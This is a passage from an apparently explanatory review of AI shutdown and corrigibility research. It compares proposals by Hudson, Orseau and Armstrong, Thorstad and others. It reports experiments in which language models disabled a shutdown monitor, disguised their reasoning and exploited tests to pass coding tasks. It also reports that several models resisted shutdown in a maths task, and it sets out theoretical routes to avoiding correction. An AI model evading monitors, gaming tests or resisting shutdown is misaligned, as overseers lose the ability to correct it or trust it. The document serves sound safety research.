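The transformed agent takes the direct route and shuts down if someone asks. The detour no longer helps, because the agent's reward is already calculated as if no request will stop it.

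Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. Until a request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The proof of equal performance assumes that the agent's actions have the same effects whatever goal it has. An extended version penalises creating other agents that would resist correction, but needs a list of the actions that create them.

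Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut them down if it detected that intention in their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 percent of the time, but this fell to 1 percent when their instructions gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent, though they still exploited the tests about 92 percent of the time. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the result may show how well these models follow a described goal rather than how they would behave after training on it.

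The transformation deals better with a wrong goal than the off-switch game does. Carey's robot with the sign error ignored shutdown orders because its faulty reward function always favoured carrying on. After the transformation, it would still wrongly prefer the risky path but would earn the bonus for shutting down on request. Carey's robot could also avoid the button by taking another route. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, so it helps here only if the other route is at least slightly worse.

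The transformed agent also plans as if nobody will interrupt it. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and −50 if someone stops it halfway, while another is worth 9 if finished and 0 if stopped. With an even chance of a shutdown, the plans are worth −20 and 4.5 on average. The agent still chooses the first, because it compares only the values of finishing, 10 and 9. Hudson accepts that an agent may do serious damage before anyone can send an update, and points to research on cautious agents as a complement.

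### What should an interruption teach?

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines whether repeated interruptions distort what an agent learns. Suppose an agent can do one job for a reward of 10 or another for a reward of 6, but operators interrupt the first job half the time, and an interrupted attempt earns 0. If the agent averages all the rewards it receives, it values the first job at 5 and switches to the second. If it leaves out the interrupted attempts, it still values the first job at 10.

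Hudson describes Orseau and Armstrong's proposal as a policy that pursues the original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, and then shuts down. According to Hudson, this requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The proposal therefore doesn't cover an agent that understands it is a machine with a switch. Nayebi adds that research on interruptibility doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that its successors accept interruption.

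Ignoring interruptions is the opposite of the agent's best policy in the off-switch game. If operators stop the better job for reasons unrelated to its value, such as maintenance, the agent gets the right estimate by leaving out the interrupted attempts. But if they stop the job because it does harm, the agent keeps valuing it at 10 and will try it again whenever they allow it. The operators then have to keep pressing the switch, even though the agent doesn't resist.

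### Does an agent have to obey every request?

Most of these designs aim to make the agent defer in every situation. Thorstad argues that the desirable behaviour depends on the situation. If the concern is existential catastrophe, an agent whose actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe must shut down on request and must not try to prevent such requests. In all other situations, it should pursue its goals competently.

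Thorstad worries that broader solutions sacrifice too much performance. His example is a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a gridworld, the agent can press a button to gain three more steps and collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral one presses it half the time. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins. It still gets a perfect "usefulness" score, because the score compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this problem.

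Thorstad also questions how much shutdown resistance there is to design against. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept going between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once their instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the models' choices in the maths task. The developers have since replaced o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so these rates may not apply to current models.

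Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that training. A reward function that makes the agent prefer shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, it then prefers to stay on. When there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions make the agent prefer to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that these reward functions aren't equally likely, because trained systems generalise from similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake probably won't steal another.

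A narrower requirement depends on somebody recognising the dangerous circumstances. If the agent does this itself, a wrong model can lead it to disobey an order it should obey. Suppose obeying a needless order loses 1 unit, ignoring a justified one loses 10,000, and the agent fails to recognise one catastrophe in ten. Obeying every order then loses less on average if more than about one order in a thousand is justified.

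Thorstad points out that a request to stop is itself evidence of danger. This helps only if the agent is open to persuasion, so it helps least with a confident agent.

### Comparing the proposals

| | Many steps | Learning | Several overseers | Wrong models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oversight Game* | yes, with shared or nearly shared rewards | the players learn when to ask and oversee | a conjecture only | an incomplete list of unsafe actions removes the protection |
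| Nayebi | only if later rounds count for very little | allows errors if they are small in every situation | one human | needs no model of the human, but accurate objectives |
| Hudson | yes | accepts updates throughout training | leaves open who may send updates | lets people correct a wrong goal, perhaps after it has done damage |
| Carey and Everitt | one request at a time | not modelled | one human | she must know enough to stop a harmful agent |
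| Orseau and Armstrong | yes | keeps interruptions from distorting it | not the subject | the agent learns nothing from a justified interruption |
| Thorstad | defines a requirement, not a mechanism | expects agents to generalise from training | doesn't settle whose request counts | the agent must recognise danger or trust the request |

Hudson's proposal comes closest to covering many steps, learning and a wrong goal together, because accepting a correction doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks it is right. Developers would still have to build the transformation correctly.

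None of the proposals has a theorem for several overseers. Nayebi's agent earns its reward by waiting for approval, but if two overseers want different things, it could earn the same reward by always asking the one who is easier to please. Hudson's agent would accept a harmful update as readily as a good one if it came through the right channel, so its safety depends on who controls that channel.

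Overman and Bayati conjecture that their guarantees extend to more players, but even people with identical interests can fail to coordinate. Suppose the agent in the lava experiment asks about a dangerous action, and either of two people could correct it. Overseeing carries a penalty of 0.1, and walking into the lava carries a penalty of 50. Each person does better to trust the agent if she is more than 99.8 percent sure that the other is overseeing. If both are that sure, nobody oversees and the agent walks into the lava.
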